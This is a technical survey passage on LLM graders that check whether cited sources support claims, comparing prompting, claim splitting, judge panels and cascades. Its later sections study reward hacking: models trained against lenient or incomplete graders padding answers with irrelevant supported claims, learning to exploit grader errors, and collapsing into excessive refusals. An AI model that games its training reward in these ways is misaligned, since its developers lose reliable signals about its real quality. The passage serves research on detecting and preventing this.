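A developer can also put labeled examples in the prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. Seo and colleagues wrote nine examples and tested twelve language models with and without them on ClearFacts, their cleaned set of claims. Eleven scored higher with the examples, and OpenAI's o1 with examples scored highest overall. Seo and colleagues suspect that instructions alone can't cover all the unusual cases. Their measure, macro F1, combines false positives and false negatives, so the higher scores don't show which of them fell.

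*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) presents FaithJudge, a method that uses much more specific examples. Before judging a summary, the grader sees other summaries of the same article, with human annotators' notes on which passages are unsupported and why. The test set, FaithBench, has 75 articles with ten summaries each. Its creators chose articles on which earlier detectors often disagreed.

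With OpenAI's o3-mini as the grader, balanced accuracy was 68.8% under the best ordinary prompt and 84.0% with the annotated summaries. As the number of examples grew, the grader caught many more unsupported summaries and rejected only slightly more supported ones. The examples thus improved the grader's ability to tell supported summaries from unsupported ones, and by much more than most prompt changes do.

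With the examples, the grader accepted 74 of 396 summaries with clearly unsupported content (19%) and rejected 27 of 203 consistent ones (13%). These figures exclude 84 summaries that the annotators called "benign" because the added details, though missing from the article, were true. Such details are still unsupported, and the grader accepted 50 of these summaries. Including all 84 raises the false positive rate to 26%.

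This approach requires people to annotate several summaries for every source. That is practical for a leaderboard that tests each new model on the same articles, but not for a product that handles new documents every day. Part of the examples' benefit may also come from showing the same mistakes that the next summary repeats, and that benefit would disappear with a new article. General examples like those of Seo and colleagues work with any source, and once written, they only make the prompt longer.

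### Splitting the claim

A grader that judges a long summary as one claim can miss a single wrong detail, but one that judges sentence by sentence has to give a verdict on the sentence with the error. Hobbs and Hinson's checker checks each sentence separately, and the table compares it with Reader A, which judged each claim whole.

| Dataset | Reader A FPR | Checker FPR | Reader A FNR | Checker FNR |
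|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN (summaries of several sentences) | 63.2% | 42.1% | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| AggreFact-XSum (one-sentence summaries) | 24.9% | 15.0% | 23.5% | 35.1% |
| WiCE (Wikipedia claims) | 16.6% | 7.3% | 11.7% | 28.8% |

On the long news summaries, the checker accepted far fewer unsupported claims and rejected only slightly more supported ones, which raised its balanced accuracy by 9 points. On the other two datasets, its balanced accuracy fell. XSum's one-sentence summaries paraphrase heavily, and on WiCE the checker wrongly rejected some fair paraphrases.

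Splitting is only one difference between the two systems, because the checker also combines three models and applies extra rules. On the news summaries, it was right about 15 claims that Reader A got wrong, and 8 of these depended on reading one sentence at a time. AI agents made that count, and no person checked it. A stronger model may not need the split. Reader C, which read each summary whole, had a balanced accuracy of 75.0% on a sample of the news summaries, compared with 77.1% for the full checker.

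Tamber and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running seven small detectors on four sets of summaries, once on whole summaries and once on the separate claims that a language model had extracted from them. Averaged over the four sets, splitting improved four of the detectors and made three worse. The RoBERTa version of MiniCheck rose from 62.5% to 68.8% in balanced accuracy, while the larger 7B version fell from 73.5% to 71.2%. GPT-4o also did worse on lists of claims than on whole summaries, though the prompts differed too.

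Because one rejected part fails the whole claim, a developer who starts splitting claims should expect to need a lower threshold for each part.

Splitting a claim into more parts requires more model calls. A summary in AggreFact-CNN has about three sentences, so checking them separately takes about three calls instead of one, plus another call if a model does the splitting.

### Panels

Combining several graders should help if they make different mistakes. Suppose three graders each accept 33% of unsupported claims and 89% of supported ones, and their errors are independent. If all three must accept a claim, the false positive rate is 0.33³ and the true positive rate is 0.89³.

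| Rule | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 33% | 89% |
| Majority of three | 25% | 97% |
| All three must accept | 4% | 70% |

Both rules would improve discrimination between supported and unsupported claims. Requiring all three graders to accept a claim still excludes many supported claims, but far fewer than raising one grader's threshold would. By the signal-detection formula, a single grader strict enough to accept only 4% of the unsupported claims would accept fewer than half of the supported ones.

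Real graders share many of their errors. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* shows this for support grading. Jev and GPT-6 Astra both judged its 495 claims, and the paper reports how often each was wrong alone and how often both were wrong. The table pools all the claims and adds the rates for a rule that accepts a claim only if both graders accept it.

| | FPR | TPR | Balanced accuracy |
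|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 23.2% | 81.8% | 79.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.1% | 73.4% | 79.6% |
| Both must accept, if errors were independent | 3.3% | 60.1% | 78.4% |
| Both must accept, actual | 12.1% | 69.4% | 78.6% |

Both models accepted 24 of the 198 unsupported claims, almost four times as many as if their errors were independent. Requiring both to accept barely lowers the false positive rate below GPT-6 Astra's, and $d'$ falls between the values for the two models alone, so for this pair the rule only exchanges some false positives for false negatives. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels, which would count against both models.

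### Fourteen judges, one blind spot

The fourteen judges of programming feedback show the same problem on a larger scale. When Jain and colleagues used a majority vote, the panel rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, compared with 25% for a typical judge alone. Voting amplifies the majority view, and most judges usually accepted invalid feedback. If the judges had been independent, the majority would have rejected even less, only about 4%.

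Jain and colleagues therefore tried a veto, which rejects a piece of feedback if at least four of the fourteen judges label it invalid. The veto accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback and rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback. If the judges had made errors independently and at the typical rates, it would have rejected about 48% of the invalid feedback and almost none of the valid feedback.

About a quarter of the invalid pieces of feedback were accepted by all fourteen judges, so no veto could have caught them. If the judges' errors had been independent, only about 2% would have been accepted by all fourteen. A veto by a single judge would also have rejected up to 42% of the valid feedback.

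The four-vote veto is slightly better than the typical judge. It rejects about 6 percentage points more of the invalid feedback and about half a point more of the valid feedback, but it takes fourteen calls instead of one. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four votes worked best. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone has a higher balanced accuracy (68.7% against 63.2%), though it rejects more than three times as much valid feedback. The veto's practical advantage is that it tolerates missing verdicts. In the raw data, where nearly a tenth of the verdicts were missing, the majority rule misjudged one system's share of valid feedback by 14.8 points.

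Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, puts a number on shared errors. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. Kohli ran nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6. By the same formula, Jev and GPT-6 Astra are together worth about 1.3.

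When all nine judges gave the same verdict, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous independent judges would almost never have been wrong. Across all pairs, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Weighting the judges by accuracy or modeling their individual errors recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared mistakes. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which human annotators disagree, so these accuracies are probably lower than they would be on ordinary claims.

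Other panels have also failed to beat their best member. On FaithBench, majority votes of three and four models reached balanced accuracies of 80.7% and 80.2%, below the 84.0% that o3-mini reached alone. Hobbs and Hinson's checker, which counts evidence against a claim only when two models agree on it, was statistically tied with Reader C alone on their sample of claims. It accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims than Reader C did and rejected 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones.

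### Correcting the panel's average

Jain and colleagues got a better result by using the panel to estimate each system's share of valid feedback rather than to correct individual verdicts. Their regression applies the pass-rate formula behind the Rogan–Gladen correction to every judge-system pair at once.

Fourteen judges and fourteen systems give 196 observed pass rates and 42 unknowns: one share for each system and two rates for each judge. A program searches for the values that best reproduce the pass rates. This search alone can produce values that preserve the judges' leniency, so the method also penalizes departures from the human labels for the systems that people have checked. The method gives the most weight to the true negative rates.

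With no human labels, the regression was off by as much as 15.8 points. With labels for one system, it matched the best veto, whose largest error was 2.8 points. With labels for five systems, its maximum error fell to 1.2 points. That figure isn't quite comparable with the veto's, because only six systems had labels. Calibrating on five left one for testing, and 1.2 is the average over the six possible choices of test system.

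The method assumes that each judge's two error rates are the same for every system. That held well enough here, but it fails when one system's mistakes are harder to spot than another's, as in the biology questions that Fiedler studied. The regression also needs every judge to grade every system, and people must label all the output of the systems used for calibration, which took about 200 hours for five of the systems. The regression corrects only the averages, so a filter built on these judges would still let the same bad feedback through.

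### Cascades

A cascade sends every claim to a cheap grader, then sends only those with low-confidence verdicts to an expensive one. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* tested this by accepting Jev's verdict when its confidence was above a cutoff and using GPT-6 Astra's otherwise. To avoid inflating the result, the study chose the cutoff on one part of the data and scored it on another. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average over the eleven datasets.

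| System | Claims sent to GPT-6 Astra | FPR | Balanced accuracy | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | none | 23.2% | 73.3% | $0.05 |
| Cascade | 30% | 19.2% | 74.1% | $2.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | all | 14.1% | 73.8% | $8.93 |

The differences in balanced accuracy are well within the margin of error. The cascade costs a third as much as GPT-6 Astra, and its false positive rate is between the two models' rates. However, there is no clear evidence that the cascade judges better than Jev, which costs about one sixtieth as much.

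Jev's confidence was also little help in choosing which claims to send on. Sending a random 31% of the claims to GPT-6 Astra gave a balanced accuracy of 73.4% for $2.81. Choosing by confidence did slightly better at all six budgets tested, but 495 claims are too few to rule out chance at most of them. A cascade depends on separating Jev's right verdicts from its wrong ones, and Jev's probabilities do this much less well than they separate supported from unsupported claims. Sending on exactly the claims that Jev got wrong would have raised balanced accuracy to 82.9%.

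The cutoff was unstable. Over 1,000 repetitions on different parts of the data, the procedure usually chose a cutoff that sent on 17% of the claims, but in a quarter of the repetitions it chose one that sent on 65%. Choosing and scoring the cutoff on the same claims would have raised the reported balanced accuracy to 75.8%, but the improvement would probably not hold on new claims.

Hobbs and Hinson's checker is also a cascade, since it consults Reader C unless Readers A and B both confidently find a claim supported. Readers A and B settled 20% of the test claims this way and were right on 98.7% of them. Their agreement can safely replace a costly check for some claims, but Reader C still had to read the other 80%.

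A panel of small models is another way to save money. Hobbs and Hinson describe RAIM, a 2026 method by Onofri and Di Pietro that combines ten open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, with weights learned from labeled data. On eight benchmarks, RAIM cost about one sixty-fourth as much as a frontier model, and its balanced accuracy was about 2.9 points lower.

Neither design helps much with the cheap grader's confident errors, because a cascade never sends those claims on. Sending them on might not help anyway. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 of Jev's confident errors, and the median verdict of three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in at least 82 of them. That paper covers grading against a rubric, not whether a source supports a claim.

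A second opinion may be more useful if it comes from different evidence instead of a different model. *JuryProbe* (2026) studies panels that judge facts without a source and wrongly agree that altered claims are true. It checks the panel's riskiest acceptances against a source. A support grader already has the source, so the nearest equivalent is a check that doesn't rely on a language model's judgment, such as searching the cited page for the words a claim quotes.

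## When the grader's verdict is used as a training reward

If a grader's verdicts also serve as a training reward, its mistakes change what the model writes afterwards, whereas a filter's mistakes affect only the text it checks.

### The training loop

In a typical setup, a model writes several cited answers to the same question. A grader checks the claims in each answer, and a program turns each answer's verdicts into a reward. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, and this repeats with new questions.

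*DR Tulu* (2025) uses a reward of this kind to train a model to write research reports. A language model compares each cited claim with the passages it cites and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. It also judges whether the passages are relevant. These judgments are combined into a score for each claim, and the average score makes up 60% of the citation reward. The rest depends on whether the citations point to passages that exist.

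*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) presents an early version of the idea, DeepMind's GopherCite. Its reward model predicted which of two answers human raters would prefer, and also learned to predict whether they would call an answer plausible and supported. This reward was less direct than the yes-or-no verdicts of a dedicated support model, which is how Leung and colleagues describe it. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) used an entailment model's support verdicts directly as a reward.

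Training takes a very large number of verdicts. For *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) sampled four answers to each of about 4,000 questions. At roughly 40 claims per answer, that is more than 600,000 claims to check. Seo and colleagues note that cost makes large models impractical as graders at this scale, so developers need small ones.

A grader's error rates are measured on text written before this training, and they can change as training changes the text. Suppose a grader accepts 60% of one rare type of unsupported claim and 0.8% of all others. If the rare type makes up 2% of unsupported claims, the overall false positive rate is about 2%. If training raises that share to half, the overall rate becomes about 30%, even though the grader has not changed. The wrong-page legal citations showed that real graders have such weak spots.

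### Which claims are worth writing

Suppose each accepted claim earns 1 point and each rejected claim costs λ points. An unsupported claim then earns on average

$$FPR - \lambda(1 - FPR)$$

This is positive whenever

$$FPR > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

At a false positive rate of 33%, adding unsupported claims pays for any λ below about 0.5. Raising the penalty removes that incentive, but it also affects supported claims, which earn TPR − λ · FNR on average. Leaving them out pays better when

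$$FNR > \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

With a false negative rate of 47%, this happens for any λ above about 1.1.

A model often doesn't know whether a claim is supported. If it estimates the chance at $q$, writing the claim pays when

$$q > \frac{\lambda/(1+\lambda) - FPR}{TPR - FPR}$$

With a perfect grader and λ = 1, the model should write any claim that has more than a 50% chance of being supported. The table shows how far real error rates would move that threshold.

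| Grader and material | Unsupported claims pay if λ is below | Supported claims don't pay if λ is above | Chance of support needed at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision models, LLM-AggreFact average | 0.5 | 8.1 | 30% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, citation report | 0.16 | 4.5 | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, citation report | 0.02 | 1.1 | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, wrong pages in court opinions | 1.7 | 23 | none |

In the last case, even a citation that the model knows to be wrong would earn points on average.

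A strict grader can also reward vague claims more than precise ones. Suppose it accepts 53% of precise supported claims but 90% of vaguer versions of them. At λ = 1, a precise claim earns 0.06 points on average and a vague one earns 0.80.

The incentive is different if the reward is an average over claims, as in *DR Tulu*. A claim then raises the expected reward only if its expected score is above the average of the others. Adding a claim with a 60% chance of acceptance to an answer that already scores 80% would lower the expected reward, even if the claim is useful. This favors short answers made of claims the grader is likely to accept.

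### The bias that F1 hides

Leung and colleagues argue that F1 hides the kind of error that training would reinforce. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B have similar F1 scores on the citation report, but by the calculation above, training with them as graders would give a model very different habits. Leung and colleagues expect a high false positive rate to teach a model to exploit the grader's leniency. A high false negative rate would make rewards scarce and could teach the model to hedge too much or cite too little.

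They consider strictness the larger problem in their test, so they advise developers to correct it before working on detecting fabricated claims. The graders were also strict about relevance, passing between 43% and 72% of the citations, while 79% were relevant according to the reference labels.

Leung and colleagues did not train a model, so these effects are predictions. Their advice also relies on error rates measured on text that did not come from models trained to pass these graders. A grader's false positive rate may be low on such text but rise once a model is trained on its verdicts.

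A human audit of another checker supports the view that support graders can be too strict. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, examined VeriScore, which extracts claims from an answer and checks them against web search results. Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. On the claims where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The sample was split evenly between accepted and rejected claims, so this implies a false positive rate of roughly 4% and a false negative rate of roughly 27%.

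### Training a model to say less

Experiments with short questions show that rewards can teach a model to withhold answers. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. When every sampled answer to a question was either wrong or an abstention, the model abstained more and more as training went on.

KnowRL, one of five training methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. With a perfect grader, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. If the grader rejected more than a third of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, abstaining would have the higher expected reward even when the model was certain to be right.

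In the reproduction, KnowRL runs collapsed into refusals when they used the released learning rate or skipped an initial stage of supervised training. A run that did neither refused 0.2% of the time near the end of training. The reward gave the model an incentive to refuse, but the training settings determined whether it collapsed into refusals. Both methods grade answers for correctness rather than support, so they show how a model responds to this incentive but not how often graders that check support would create it.

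### A weak grader and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of training against a lenient grader. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, with a grader checking each answer against a list of criteria. For many criteria, the grader had to decide whether the answer contained a particular fact, which is similar to judging whether a source supports a claim, except that there is no source.

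One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another used GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 76% to 83% of the criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92%. The panel had no part in the training. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the grader that all three panel members rejected.

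| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then leveled off. The growing share of bad credits could mean that the model was learning to exploit the grader, but random errors would also make up a larger share of new credits once real improvements ran out. HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, provides stronger evidence of exploitation. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended. Each setting had only one run.

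These mistakes resemble those of graders that check whether a source supports a claim. In 36% of the cases where the grader wrongly gave credit, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the grader credited something the answer only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a match in topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix was similar for both. As training went on, the model's answers led the graders to make more of the same kinds of error, in nearly the same proportions.

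### Supported claims that don't answer the question

A model can also raise its reward without causing grading errors. Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with a fast version of VeriScore as part of the reward. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model from an early experiment said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The grader correctly accepted these facts, but they did not answer the question.

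The table shows the results of training with different rewards, averaged over six benchmarks. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Claims accepted | Accepted claims per answer | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Share of claims accepted | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share and number accepted | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
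| Share accepted and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The reward with the best support scores produced the least preferred answers. Adding a judgment of relevance fixed this with little loss in support. For the final evaluation, Chen and colleagues used the original VeriScore, which runs on different models from the training version, so the gain is not specific to one model. But the two versions share a design and may make the same errors, and no people checked the results.

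Amatya and colleagues could not reproduce the gain. In their run, the share of biography claims accepted rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell. They used about a tenth as much training as the original, so the result doesn't refute the method. On a common benchmark, none of the five methods gave a substantial improvement over the untrained model.

They also found that the reward from Chen and colleagues rises with the number of supported but irrelevant claims, which they describe as reward hacking. But their own counts show little sign that training increased such claims. Removing irrelevant claims from the biographies eliminated about 1.1 supported claims per answer for the trained model and 1.4 for the untrained one. The short training run may not have been enough for the model to learn to exploit the reward.

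A stronger grader doesn't solve the problem if the criteria are incomplete. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the three models on the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the criteria. Without the criteria, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%, rating the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this is because about 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded including something, and very little penalized errors or padding.

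### When an imperfect reward is good enough

Training can succeed with a grader that makes many mistakes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model a common training method that compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If $p$ is the chance that the model gives a bad answer, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $J$ is Youden's J, TPR − FPR. If $J$ is positive, bad answers die out. If it is negative, they take over. In this model, errors that leave $J$ above zero slow the learning but don't change where it ends. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors showed the predicted reversal at $J = 0$.

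All four rows of the incentive table have a positive $J$, which means only that supported claims receive more reward than unsupported ones on average. A model that chooses how many claims to write can still increase its reward by adding bad claims or leaving out good ones. The formula assumes that every bad answer has the same chance of acceptance. If a grader accepts 53% of supported claims, any type of unsupported claim that it accepts more often than that could become more common. Rad and colleagues also note that the error rates may drift during training.

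Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much error training can tolerate. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs and reversed all the test results in randomly chosen groups of answers. With 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within 1 percentage point of the score without errors, though the margin of error allows a loss of almost 3 points. With 30% reversed, the score was about 2 points lower than without errors.

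Random reversals give a model no pattern to learn, but a real grader may make the same mistake every time. Plesner and colleagues say that their artificial errors don't represent such persistent mistakes. They also tried two language models as graders, with one run each. The model being trained scored 0.487 before training and reached 0.900 when trained with real test results. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, its score peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the reward from the grader kept rising. That was still higher than before training, although some of the gain may come from learning the required format.

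Together, these experiments suggest that an imperfect reward works when the grader favors good answers over every common type of bad one, its errors don't follow a pattern the model can learn, and the reward covers the qualities that matter besides support. No experiment here tests all three conditions with a grader that checks claims against fixed sources.

### Checking the reward during training

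The training reward alone can't show when a model has started to exploit the grader. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, the reward was still rising at the end, well after the panel's score had peaked. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore grades the model's answers every 20 steps with both the training grader and a stronger model from another family. It tracks the gap between the two graders' scores and the share of criteria that only the training grader accepts. Neither measure detects mistakes that both graders make.

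*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training with automatic checks that accepted too many wrong answers. It found inflated rewards mainly on the tasks used for training, and recommends measuring the reward on other tasks. Three unrelated models produced the same typical wrong answers before any training, so a gap in the checks may affect many models in the same way.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no second grader. They have the model write answers with the criteria in view, then measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the criteria are hidden. The drop shrinks as the model learns what the criteria require. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) test warning signs another way in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based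 Reinforcement Learning*. They plant a known bias in the grader so that they can see when the model begins to exploit it.

None of these checks replaces human labels on the model's current output. For GopherCite, Menick and colleagues collected new human ratings of answers from their best current models, retrained the reward model on the enlarged set, and trained the writer again. They ran this cycle four times for short answers and twice more for long ones. Human raters also judged the final answers both plausible and supported for 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions asking for explanations.
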